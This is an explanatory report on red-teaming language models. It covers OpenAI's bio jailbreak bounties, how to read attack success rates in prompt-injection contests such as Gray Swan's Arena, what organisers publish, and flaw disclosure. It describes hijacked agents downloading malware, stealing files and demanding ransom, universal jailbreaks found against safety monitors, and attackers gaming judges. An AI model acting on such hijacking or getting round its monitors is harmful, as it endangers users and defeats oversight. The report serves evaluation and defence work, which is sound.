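OpenAI has run similar but private challenges since July 2025. The first, announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), concerned ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed within two months. The third, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026. In July, OpenAI made the series a permanent programme with *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

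| Start | Target | Questions one prompt had to answer | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop application | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI chooses the participants by inviting people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and considering applications from others, who give their name, affiliation and experience. The 2025 rounds asked for a background in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk, and for a 150-word plan. Everyone accepted has to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but these terms also cover failed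 attempts.

The rules have changed between rounds. From GPT-5 onwards, the winning prompt had to get the model to answer every question without setting off OpenAI's moderation, which the first announcement did not require. Both 2025 rounds offered $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all ten questions using several different prompts. The GPT-5.5 round dropped this prize and left any reward for partial success to OpenAI's discretion. It also halved the number of questions, which should have made a universal jailbreak easier to find. The jailbreak in the earlier example, which had an 80% chance of working on each question, would work on all five 33% of the time.

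OpenAI does not appear to have published results for any of these rounds. It does not say in its announcements whether anyone won, how many people took part or how long they spent. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July. For the permanent programme, OpenAI promises to tell participants about changes in scope but does not commit to publishing findings.

A winner could not announce the result without breaking the agreement, so this silence does not show that nobody succeeded. A handful of people may have tried for a few evenings, or a hundred experts may have failed after months of work, which would be much stronger evidence that the safeguard works. Without knowing how many hours people spent, outsiders cannot make even the rough calculation possible for Anthropic's bounty. Some capable attackers may also have stayed away because they wanted to publish.

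The higher prize is weak evidence that no one had claimed the original one. The original GPT-5.5 terms promised $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak, so OpenAI would have had little reason to double the reward during testing if someone had already won it. But the July announcement no longer mentions being first, and OpenAI may have decided to pay for several jailbreaks. It may also have raised the prize to attract better attackers.

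OpenAI does publish some results from other tests of the same safeguards, and they are a reason for caution. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.6 system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them very hard to find. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its tests before the launch, often within hours. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its decisions in real time. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

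The institute's success in cybersecurity does not show that the biology safeguards would fail as quickly, because OpenAI's monitor caught about 95% of the risky biology examples in the company's own tests, compared with 81% for cybersecurity. But the safeguards for both subjects share the same basic monitoring design. FAR.AI's leaderboard study found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in either subject that same July, which does not contradict the institute's result because the study's attackers could not see the monitor.

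OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks with its own software. If outsiders have tried the biology challenge on the new model, the results are not public.

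## What an attack success rate does and does not measure

Published attack success rates range from below 1% to 100%, sometimes for the same contest. Buyers and developers use them to decide which model is safer or whether a defence works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use an analogy from medicine to argue that the rates often cannot support such conclusions.

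Red-teamers often compare attack success rates that measure different things, because the term has no fixed definition. Medical researchers would be unlikely to make the equivalent mistake in a drug trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors treat each percentage as an estimate of the survival rate in a wider population that includes future patients. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and three years in the other, the comparison would be meaningless, however many patients were in the trial.

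Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To define the quantity, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and what the attackers know and can do. A margin of error covers only sampling error, so it can be tiny even when the rate measures the wrong thing. These conditions don't apply to red-teaming that aims only to prove that a failure exists.

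### Attempts, submissions and tasks

In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants saw what the agent did before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of those succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts.

The higher figure partly measures how well participants recognised their own successes. A cautious participant who submits only attempts that clearly worked will have a high success rate against any model. The lower figure is less flawed, but it may be slightly too low because Dziemian and colleagues count every attempt that participants did not submit as a failure. Nobody judged those attempts, and a few may have worked.

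The choice of denominator also changes how far apart two models appear. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, another 2025 model, which is a 17-fold difference. At least one attack worked in 100% of scenarios for Gemini and 35% for Claude, about a threefold difference. A company that wants to know what share of attacks would get through needs the first comparison, but the second is more relevant if a single success would be a disaster.

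Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge produced three very different figures.

| Reported rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | Successes as a share of all attempts on the 22 models |
| 12.7% | An "average" with no clear denominator |
| 100% | Share of tasks at which participants got every model to fail |

The first figure can be checked against the results that Gray Swan published for each model, which add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, or 3.46%. The 12.7% comes from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which defines the rate as successes divided by "user sessions" but does not define a session. That figure cannot be an average of the per-model rates in the paper's chart, because the highest of those is 6.7%.

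If 62,137 successes are 12.7% of the total, the total is about 489,000, or 27% of the attempts. Participants in the later contest submitted a similar share of their attempts, so the 12.7% may be a rate per submission. It could also be an average of the rates for the 44 tasks, but a simple average does not quite fit. With the paper's rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, the average would be 12.5% if 14 tasks were indirect and 13.0% if 15 were. Some models joined late and may have missed some tasks, which could explain the difference. Submissions seem the likelier denominator, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

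Press coverage repeated the confusion. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average. A caption in The Decoder said that the chart of the models' rates, which ran from 1.5% to 6.7%, showed how often a model "fails at least once", but by that measure every model would have scored 100%. In a talk in December 2025, Zou described the same contest both as a 100% success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats (the published totals give one in 29). Both descriptions are roughly right, but someone who heard only the first would think the danger much greater than someone who heard only the second.

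### Repeated tries

Despite its name, an attack success rate is often the share of goals that attackers achieved, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. Researchers can therefore raise it by allowing more tries at each goal. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

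1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attacks and 99% after 1,000. In Gray Swan's summary of the Arena, Dziemian warns that 0.5% is a serious risk for an agent that handles thousands of outside inputs a day. The warning is reasonable, but K counts only attacks, and most emails an assistant reads contain none. An assistant that receives 1,000 emails a day, two of them hostile, faces about 730 attacks a year.

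Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, in which one method got many more tries than the other. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%. For the first, the researchers who ran the comparison generated 392 replies to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising reply was harmful. For the second, they judged only one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would work at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

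The 392 replies came from 49 different settings of the model, some of which made its choice of words more random. The original researchers had concluded that certain settings made the model more vulnerable. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. However, the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness. More random settings made many requests less likely to succeed, but they gave requests that had almost never worked a small chance of working on each reply, which added up over 49 replies.

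The team then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. It sent Llama 2 unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, with the model's sampling set to be very random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works should show that it beats sending the unaltered request the same number of times.

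### Unequal difficulty and effort

The formula for repeated tries is misleading when p is an average over different tasks. Participants in the Arena made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the average 0.5% chance of success, each scenario would have an 80% chance of at least one success, and participants would be expected to beat the model in about 30 scenarios. They beat it in 13, or 35%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even 0.45%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.5%, would predict at least one success in 77% of scenarios.

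The prediction assumes that the scenarios were equally hard. If 13 had a success rate of 1.42% and the other 24 were impossible, the average would still be 0.5%, but after 324 tries at each scenario, participants would have beaten almost all of the 13 and none of the rest.

Uneven effort can have much the same effect. If the scenarios were equally hard but participants made 11,500 of their attempts on 13 of them, the other 24 would get about 21 attempts each, enough for only a 10% chance of a success in each. Participants would then expect to beat the model in about 15 scenarios. Both explanations probably apply, because scenarios differed and participants could choose which ones to work on. For a given number of successes, an even spread produces the highest expected number of beaten scenarios, so applying the formula to an average usually overestimates how many will be beaten.

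The 24 unbeaten scenarios were not necessarily safe. If participants made 324 attempts at one of them and all failed, a success rate of up to 0.9%, nearly twice the model's average, would still be plausible by the calculation used for the inbox example.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's testing body, CAISI, reports the same pattern in a controlled test. CAISI staff tried to make an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since replaced, carry out five harmful tasks. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When staff made 25 attempts at each task and counted any success, the average rose only to 80%. If the tasks had been equally hard, at least one of the 25 attempts at each would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than the 57% average suggested.

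The tasks also differed in how much harm they could do. One required the agent only to send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another required it to steal files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average gives these equal weight. CAISI singles out a task that was dangerous and often successful, in which the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent would learn more from that result than from the 57% average.

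According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance of achieving each goal follows the simple formula as tries increase, but the average over many goals rises much more slowly because a few are extremely hard. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this by assuming that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of goals not yet achieved after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is smaller if more of the goals are nearly impossible. With α = 0.5, for example, attackers need four times as many tries to halve that share.

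Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They warn that their estimates hold only for the requests, attack, model and judge they tested. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a regular pattern, and suggests that an apparent change in the pattern at very large numbers of tries comes from the limited size of the datasets. Long-range forecasts are fragile because they depend most on the hardest requests, for which researchers have seen the fewest successes.

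The number of tries can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of failing at each of ten tasks, while another always fails at two and never at the other eight. After one try at each task, the first model looks safer (10% against 20%). After 50 tries at each, it has almost certainly failed at all ten, while the second has still failed at only two. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. An attack that made random changes to the text was less successful than a more sophisticated one on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

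### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

A test also has to use requests that a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from the earlier study of 17 jailbreaks and found questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully. That study had reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. But Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in this category. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would get the worst possible score, even though most of its answers would be allowed or debatable.

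Even with well-chosen requests, the judge makes mistakes. Let a be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures it wrongly passes. On average, the judge will report:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems (a = 0.5) and a judge that correctly judges 80% of the answers from each but makes a different kind of mistake on each system.

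| System | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

System B appears considerably less safe, although only the judge's errors differ. The gap could be even larger, because if a system's true rate is 50%, a judge with 80% accuracy could produce a measured rate anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on whether it mostly misses successes or counts failures as successes. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

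Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook a safe response typical of Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Jailbreaks that confuse a model can also produce rambling answers that judges wrongly count as successes. If researchers measure both error rates for each system, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

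a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. The correction becomes unreliable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because the two error rates are then close together and small mistakes in measuring them change the result a lot.

False positives distort an attack success rate most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. The paper estimates that the simple text-matching judges supplied with most such tools catch about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of failures as successes. If the true success rate were 1%, such a judge would report about 31%, and 97% of the successes it reported would be false.

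The contests used better judges, but participants had a reason to look for the judges' weaknesses. The appeals process in the 2025 challenge did little to correct undeserved successes, because nobody had a reason to appeal them. It mostly corrected errors that made models look safer than they were.

The organisers later read a sample of submissions and found that some had been wrongly counted as successes. One participant repeated a single word that French and English share, and a judge looking for forbidden French text accepted it. Another convinced an agent that an inflated price was legitimate, although the task required the agent to break the rules knowingly. Because participants saw each verdict immediately, they could keep adjusting an attack until the judge accepted it, even if it didn't meet the task's requirements. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers may therefore understate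 its error rate in a contest.

In most of the Arena's scenarios, a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action, which leaves less room for judging errors. The verdict on concealment was less clear-cut, and the organisers based its pass mark of 7 out of 10 on experience with earlier contests, without tuning it on the Arena's data. Small errors matter most for the safest models. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% represents only about 60 successes, so if the judges had wrongly passed 0.2% of attempts, the true rate would have been 0.3%.

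### Who attacks and when they stop

Any success rate also depends on the attackers. In the controlled test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. American and British government red-teamers then used one set of tasks to develop new attacks on that model, and tried them on a separate set. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model had not changed, so someone who saw only the 11% rate would have learned little about how it would fare against a determined expert.

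A contest's attack success rate depends on who chooses to enter and how many attempts each person makes. The 50 most active participants in the Arena accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts by different people. But Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate range of only 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on tool-using agents, which suggests that they treated every attempt as independent.

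Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how similar the results of those attempts are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With m = 4,800 and a ρ of just 0.01, the variance is 49 times as large and the margin of error 7 times as large, so the margin for the Arena's overall rate of 3.2% would grow from 0.07 percentage points to about half a point. This ρ is only illustrative, since nobody has published the real value. A wider margin also doesn't correct for the skilled attackers who never entered.

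Contest rules also affect when people stop. In 2025, Gray Swan's main rankings counted only one success per participant for each combination of task and model, so anyone who had succeeded had little reason to continue with that combination. Suppose an expert succeeds on the second try and a beginner on the hundredth, and both stop. Together they have two successes in 102 attempts, a rate of 2%. If each had made 100 attempts at the same individual success rates, they would have had about 51 successes in 200 attempts, or 26%. The model and the people are the same in both cases, but the first rate is lower because the beginner made 100 of the 102 attempts.

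Attackers also learn during a contest, which makes it harder to compare models that join at different times. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end of the 2025 challenge, and participants made only 13,958 attempts on it, compared with more than 110,000 on one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that the late start may have inflated o3's success rate of 2.5%, presumably because participants arrived with attacks that had already worked on other models.

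A single discovery can change a model's result. In the Arena, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants found templates that worked in many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked widely. In each of the four families with the widest reach, a different person had written all the attacks. Some models might have looked noticeably safer if those four people had not taken part during the three weeks.

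### How far contests can rank models

Dziemian and colleagues accept that the absolute rates do not measure security in real use, but they defend the comparison between models. The Arena gave each participant a different random set of code names for the models and listed them alphabetically by code name, so no model benefited from its reputation or its place in the list. Most models faced similar numbers of attackers. The ranking also stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, which would be unlikely if it depended on luck on a few days.

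These precautions address the objection that participants singled out certain models, but they do not correct errors that stay the same throughout a contest. If a judge were consistently more lenient towards one model's answers, the ranking would be wrong even though it was stable.

The models also did not all face the same test. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's SecAlign could not process images, so the organisers left them out of the eight scenarios in which agents operated a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly in those scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report that without them it would still have had the highest attack success rate, but by a much smaller margin. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves.

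The best check on the ranking came after the contest, when the organisers ran a fixed collection of successful attacks on every model that could process them. This removed differences in how hard attackers tried on each model and when they stopped. Claude models still did best overall, and attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most vulnerable by a wide margin, was no longer last. Attacks on it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

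The collection was uneven, with 344 attacks that had first worked on Gemini and only 44 that had first worked on Opus. The organisers kept each model's own attacks in its test, which counted against the models that had contributed most. The large gap between Opus and Gemini remained when the method changed, so it probably reflects a real difference between the models. The order of models with similar rates is much less certain. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, says the models "differed sharply" in how many successful attacks participants found, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

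### A checklist for reading a reported rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring before they start, make sure the measure supports the comparison they want, check that their requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. Few published results meet all of these standards, so readers have to check some of this themselves.

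- **Denominator.** Divide the published successes by the published attempts. If the answer differs from the headline rate, find out what the researchers divided by before using the figure.
- **Tries per goal.** Compare two rates only if attackers had the same number of tries. For a new jailbreak, look for the result of repeating the plain request equally often.
- **Individual tasks.** Look up the tasks closest to the intended use and the ones that would do the most harm. If the report gives only an average, do not use it to predict how many tasks would fail after many tries.
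- **Requests.** Read a few of them. If an ordinary person could reasonably ask them, a high rate may show only that the model is helpful.
- **Judge.** Look for both error rates, measured on each model. If the reported rate is close to the judge's false positive rate, most of the successes may be false.
- **Attackers.** Find out how many people did most of the work, what they knew about the system, what the prizes rewarded and when participants had a reason to stop.
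- **System.** Check the model's version and settings, and whether the developer's usual filters were on.
- **Ranking.** Check that every model faced the same tasks over the same period. Treat models with similar rates as tied unless a second method puts them in the same order.

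## What organisers publish and what they withhold

Readers can recalculate an attack success rate from the counts of attempts and successes, but they need the attacks and the model's replies to find a judge's mistakes. Organisers release anything from every attempt to nothing, and some combine several of the levels in this table.

| What the organiser releases | Examples | What outsiders still cannot check |
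|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | SaTML 2024, Microsoft's email contest | Practice away from the contest's website |
| A written account | DEF CON 2024, Anthropic's classifier bounties | Attempts that the account leaves out |
| The test environment without the attacks | The test kit from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Whether the judges were right about the contest's successes |
| Scores on a private benchmark | The benchmark from Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge | Whether the attacks are varied, and whether a model has trained on them |
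| Data for developers and governments only | The Arena's full records | What the recipients do with the data |
| Nothing | The US standards agency's 2024 exercise, OpenAI's biology bounties | What testers found and whether anyone repaired it |

The public dataset of DEF CON 2023 conversations is large, but it omits the models' names, which would be the most useful column. According to the summary that OODA Loop reprints, the authors who wrote the report on the event included staff of Cohere and of Google, which had supplied a model, and all the event's corporate and government partners received the report for review before publication. The authors describe their analysis as independent. Nothing suggests that a company demanded changes, but outsiders never saw the draft.

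### Who received what from the Arena

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows how an organiser can give different groups different amounts of data.

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The scenarios, the judging system and 95 successful attacks on one open model |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks |
| Developers | All the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
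| The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI | Everything |

The public kit lets researchers run new attacks on any model, read the criteria for success and see how the judge handles those attacks. It does not help anyone recheck the contest's 8,648 successes, and it lacks the records of each person's attempts that outsiders would need to calculate a proper margin of error.

The 95 public attacks, about a third of the Qwen attacks in the benchmark, all worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model. Dziemian says this makes them safe to publish. It also makes them almost useless for comparing commercial products. Someone who ran only these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably conclude that it was nearly immune, although 45% of the full benchmark worked on it. The public attacks may also be less safe to publish than they look, because Gray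 Swan ran each one only once on each model, and an attack that works one time in ten would usually fail a single trial.

Dziemian and colleagues do not make clear which developers received data. They write in one place that they share it with the "respective frontier labs" and in another that they share it with "lab partners involved in this competition". They name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as collaborators on the scenarios, but not Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. Developers that did receive data got only part of it. OpenAI's share would include the attacks on GPT-5 but not those on Claude Opus 4.5, which were the most likely to work on other companies' models.

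The two government institutes can run the whole benchmark without Gray Swan, so they are in the best position to find a systematic error in it. But both gave feedback on the scoring and scenarios, and CAISI also contributed to the analysis, so they would partly be checking their own work.

### Private leaderboards and public write-ups

Gray Swan's plans for its 2025 agent challenge were more restrictive, though not entirely clear. Zou and colleagues write in the abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that they are releasing the benchmark, but in the body they say they plan to publish the test cases and keep the leaderboard private, to discourage misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. They probably meant that the scenarios would be public and the collected attacks would not.

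A private leaderboard lets a buyer compare many models on the same attacks, if the buyer trusts whoever runs it. Public write-ups from judged contests are more useful to an engineer, who can follow the method, reproduce the failure and test a repair. But a buyer cannot tell from write-ups about one model, such as those on gpt-oss-20b, whether a competitor's model is any better.

Mistakes in a private test can also go unnoticed for longer. In the September 2026 system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic disclosed an error in Gray Swan's evaluations for earlier cards. Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking", but the models' extended reasoning was on because the default settings of Anthropic's API had changed. Those runs used Gray Swan's automated attacker, not the contest benchmark. Gray Swan found the mistake itself,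 which readers of the earlier cards could hardly have done from a table of percentages.

### The NIST exercise

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation. The organisers completed a report, but NIST never published it.

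The targets were Meta's Llama, Synthesia's video avatar generator, Anote's platform for building AI models, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the red teams were to look for weaknesses in each product and to find out whether AI 600-1, NIST's list of generative AI risks, was useful as a guide for red-teaming.

The Decoder reports that participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when users asked in certain languages other than English, and other systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. Participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. That finding might have been the most widely useful, because organisations that never use Llama or Synthesia still rely on NIST's guidance.

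Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment, so the political explanation depends on unnamed sources. It is plausible but probably incomplete, since a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden.

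NIST did publish some of its red-teaming from that autumn. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), released in November, reports on the related pilot and covers seven applications from five organisations. The scenarios involved television spoilers, meal plans and travel directions, which are much less sensitive than terrorism or personal data. This is consistent with the political explanation, but also with NIST merely being cautious about naming companies whose products had failed.

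In its AI action plan of July 2025, the White House called for much the same kind of testing and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. NIST could have used the exercise to decide which categories needed clearer definitions, but without the report, outsiders cannot join that discussion or compare the revisions with the evidence.

Basic facts about the exercise remain uncertain. The Decoder reports about 40 participants, while Kennedy and colleagues say the team came from the 30 highest scorers in the earlier online round. Their paper, published a year after the event, still refers to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". Company representatives attended, so the developers may have fixed some of the 139 weaknesses, but outsiders cannot tell which ones.

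### How much to publish

Publishing a study's details lets other researchers find its errors. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that some "harmful" requests in an earlier study were ordinary questions because they could read the requests. They could also rerun a published experiment because they knew its settings. If the original researchers had released only scores, their conclusions would have been much harder to challenge.

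Small developers also have more to gain than large ones when organisers publish their data. Under the Arena's terms, a new company with a closed model can use the kit, try 95 weak attacks and request a score on the rest. A large partner can train on thousands of attacks against its own models and every developer's open models. If that training works, the contest will have widened the gap between the two companies. A public dataset like Microsoft's gives both the same material, though the larger company has more resources to use it.

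The main argument for secrecy is that criminals could use the attacks on products that people depend on. This was a serious concern when the Arena's results came out, because its attacks worked on models then in use. The danger from any one collection should shrink as developers replace those models, but older open-weight models stay in use without fixes, and attacks that beat a strong model often work on weaker ones too. Some of the attacks from the 2025 challenge may already be public, since the rules required participants to keep them private for only 30 days after the contest.

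Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the benchmark. Gray Swan withholds part of the Arena's data from them for this reason, but dividing the data by model protects the benchmark only partly. One participant succeeded against nine models with 63 nearly identical attacks. A developer that received a few of these could train its model to resist the template they share, and the model would then do well on copies the developer had never received.

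A delayed release would answer most of these objections. Gray Swan already replaces its attacks as it runs new contests, so it could publish an old collection once a newer one had replaced it. Researchers could then check the earlier judging and small developers would get the data, although users of open models that haven't been fixed would still face some risk. Gray Swan's published terms for the Arena set no date for releasing the withheld attacks.

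### Where the results go next

Gray Swan gives developers the attacks so that they can train defences. Outsiders cannot check how much developers train on them, or separate the effect of this training from other changes between models. They can more easily see when developers reuse the contest's scenarios, as OpenAI did in its test of GPT-Red.

Anthropic's system cards now also regularly include results from tests that use contest attacks. An earlier card has a section on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which came from the 2025 challenge. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, failed 4.7% of the time after one attack and 63% after 100 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

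For the September 2026 card, Gray Swan tested newer models on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from its public contests. It chose attacks that had worked on many models. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
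| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text | 9.2% |

Most other companies' models failed between 24% and 53% of the time after 15 attempts. The gap is large, but the test conditions differed. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's standard filters, which sometimes passed a request to an older Claude model, and tested competitors through their public services, with whatever protection those included. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's failure rate on this test was about 0.07% with or without switching to the older model.

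Anthropic also stopped reporting results for models that contest participants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model put it at a disadvantage. This makes the comparison among the remaining models fairer, but the figures now measure resistance to attacks written for other models, which is an easier test than a contest. Anthropic does not say in its account of the benchmark whether Gray Swan excluded attacks that Anthropic had received for training, and outsiders cannot check without the data.

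The same card shows how much harder attacks are to resist when the attacker adapts. Gray Swan trained a new version of its automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it on the same scenarios. Without the prompt injection filters, 57% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Fixed contest attacks on coding agents had succeeded only 0.3% of the time, even with 15 tries. But all of the automated attacker's successes came when an older model answered in Fable 5.1's place. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a failure, so the weakness lay in the system around the model.

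*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the next card, for Fable 5.2, which also has a section on prompt injection. OpenAI's cards offer less certain evidence of reuse. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from "previous testing periods" on GPT-6 Astra, which could mean contest attacks or only the company's own. Early in 2026, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, had no equivalent of an outside test in which the jailbreak rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over longer conversations. OpenAI has since published more about robustness, including GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6 Sol.

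Governments use the results in their own evaluations. CAISI plans to improve its security measurements with the Arena's data and to advise on the design of later contests. It has published an evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. If it used private contest attacks in another such comparison, DeepSeek could not check whether the attacks were a fair test of its models.

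The US defence department has similar plans for the results of a crowdsourced exercise that Humane Intelligence ran on AI in military medicine. CDO Magazine reports that the department expects the exercise to produce benchmark datasets for judging future vendors. A vendor that fails will want to see the questions, but if the department shows them to vendors beforehand, it will need new ones for the next purchase.

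## How researchers report flaws and what protects them

Contest organisers tell participants where to send an attack, what evidence to include and when they may publish it. Someone who finds a flaw outside a contest has to work this out alone, and may have broken the developer's terms of service by looking for it.

In 2023, outside researchers found that an odd but harmless-looking request made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produce fragments of its training data, including parts of names, phone numbers and email addresses. WIRED reports that they worked with OpenAI to get the flaw fixed before revealing it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the affected company privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes so that others can learn from the mistake.

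### Where to send a report

Researchers who find a flaw can have trouble working out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. OpenAI ran two of the 12 systems, one for security vulnerabilities and one for content that breaks its policies, and a leak of personal data could plausibly belong in either. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

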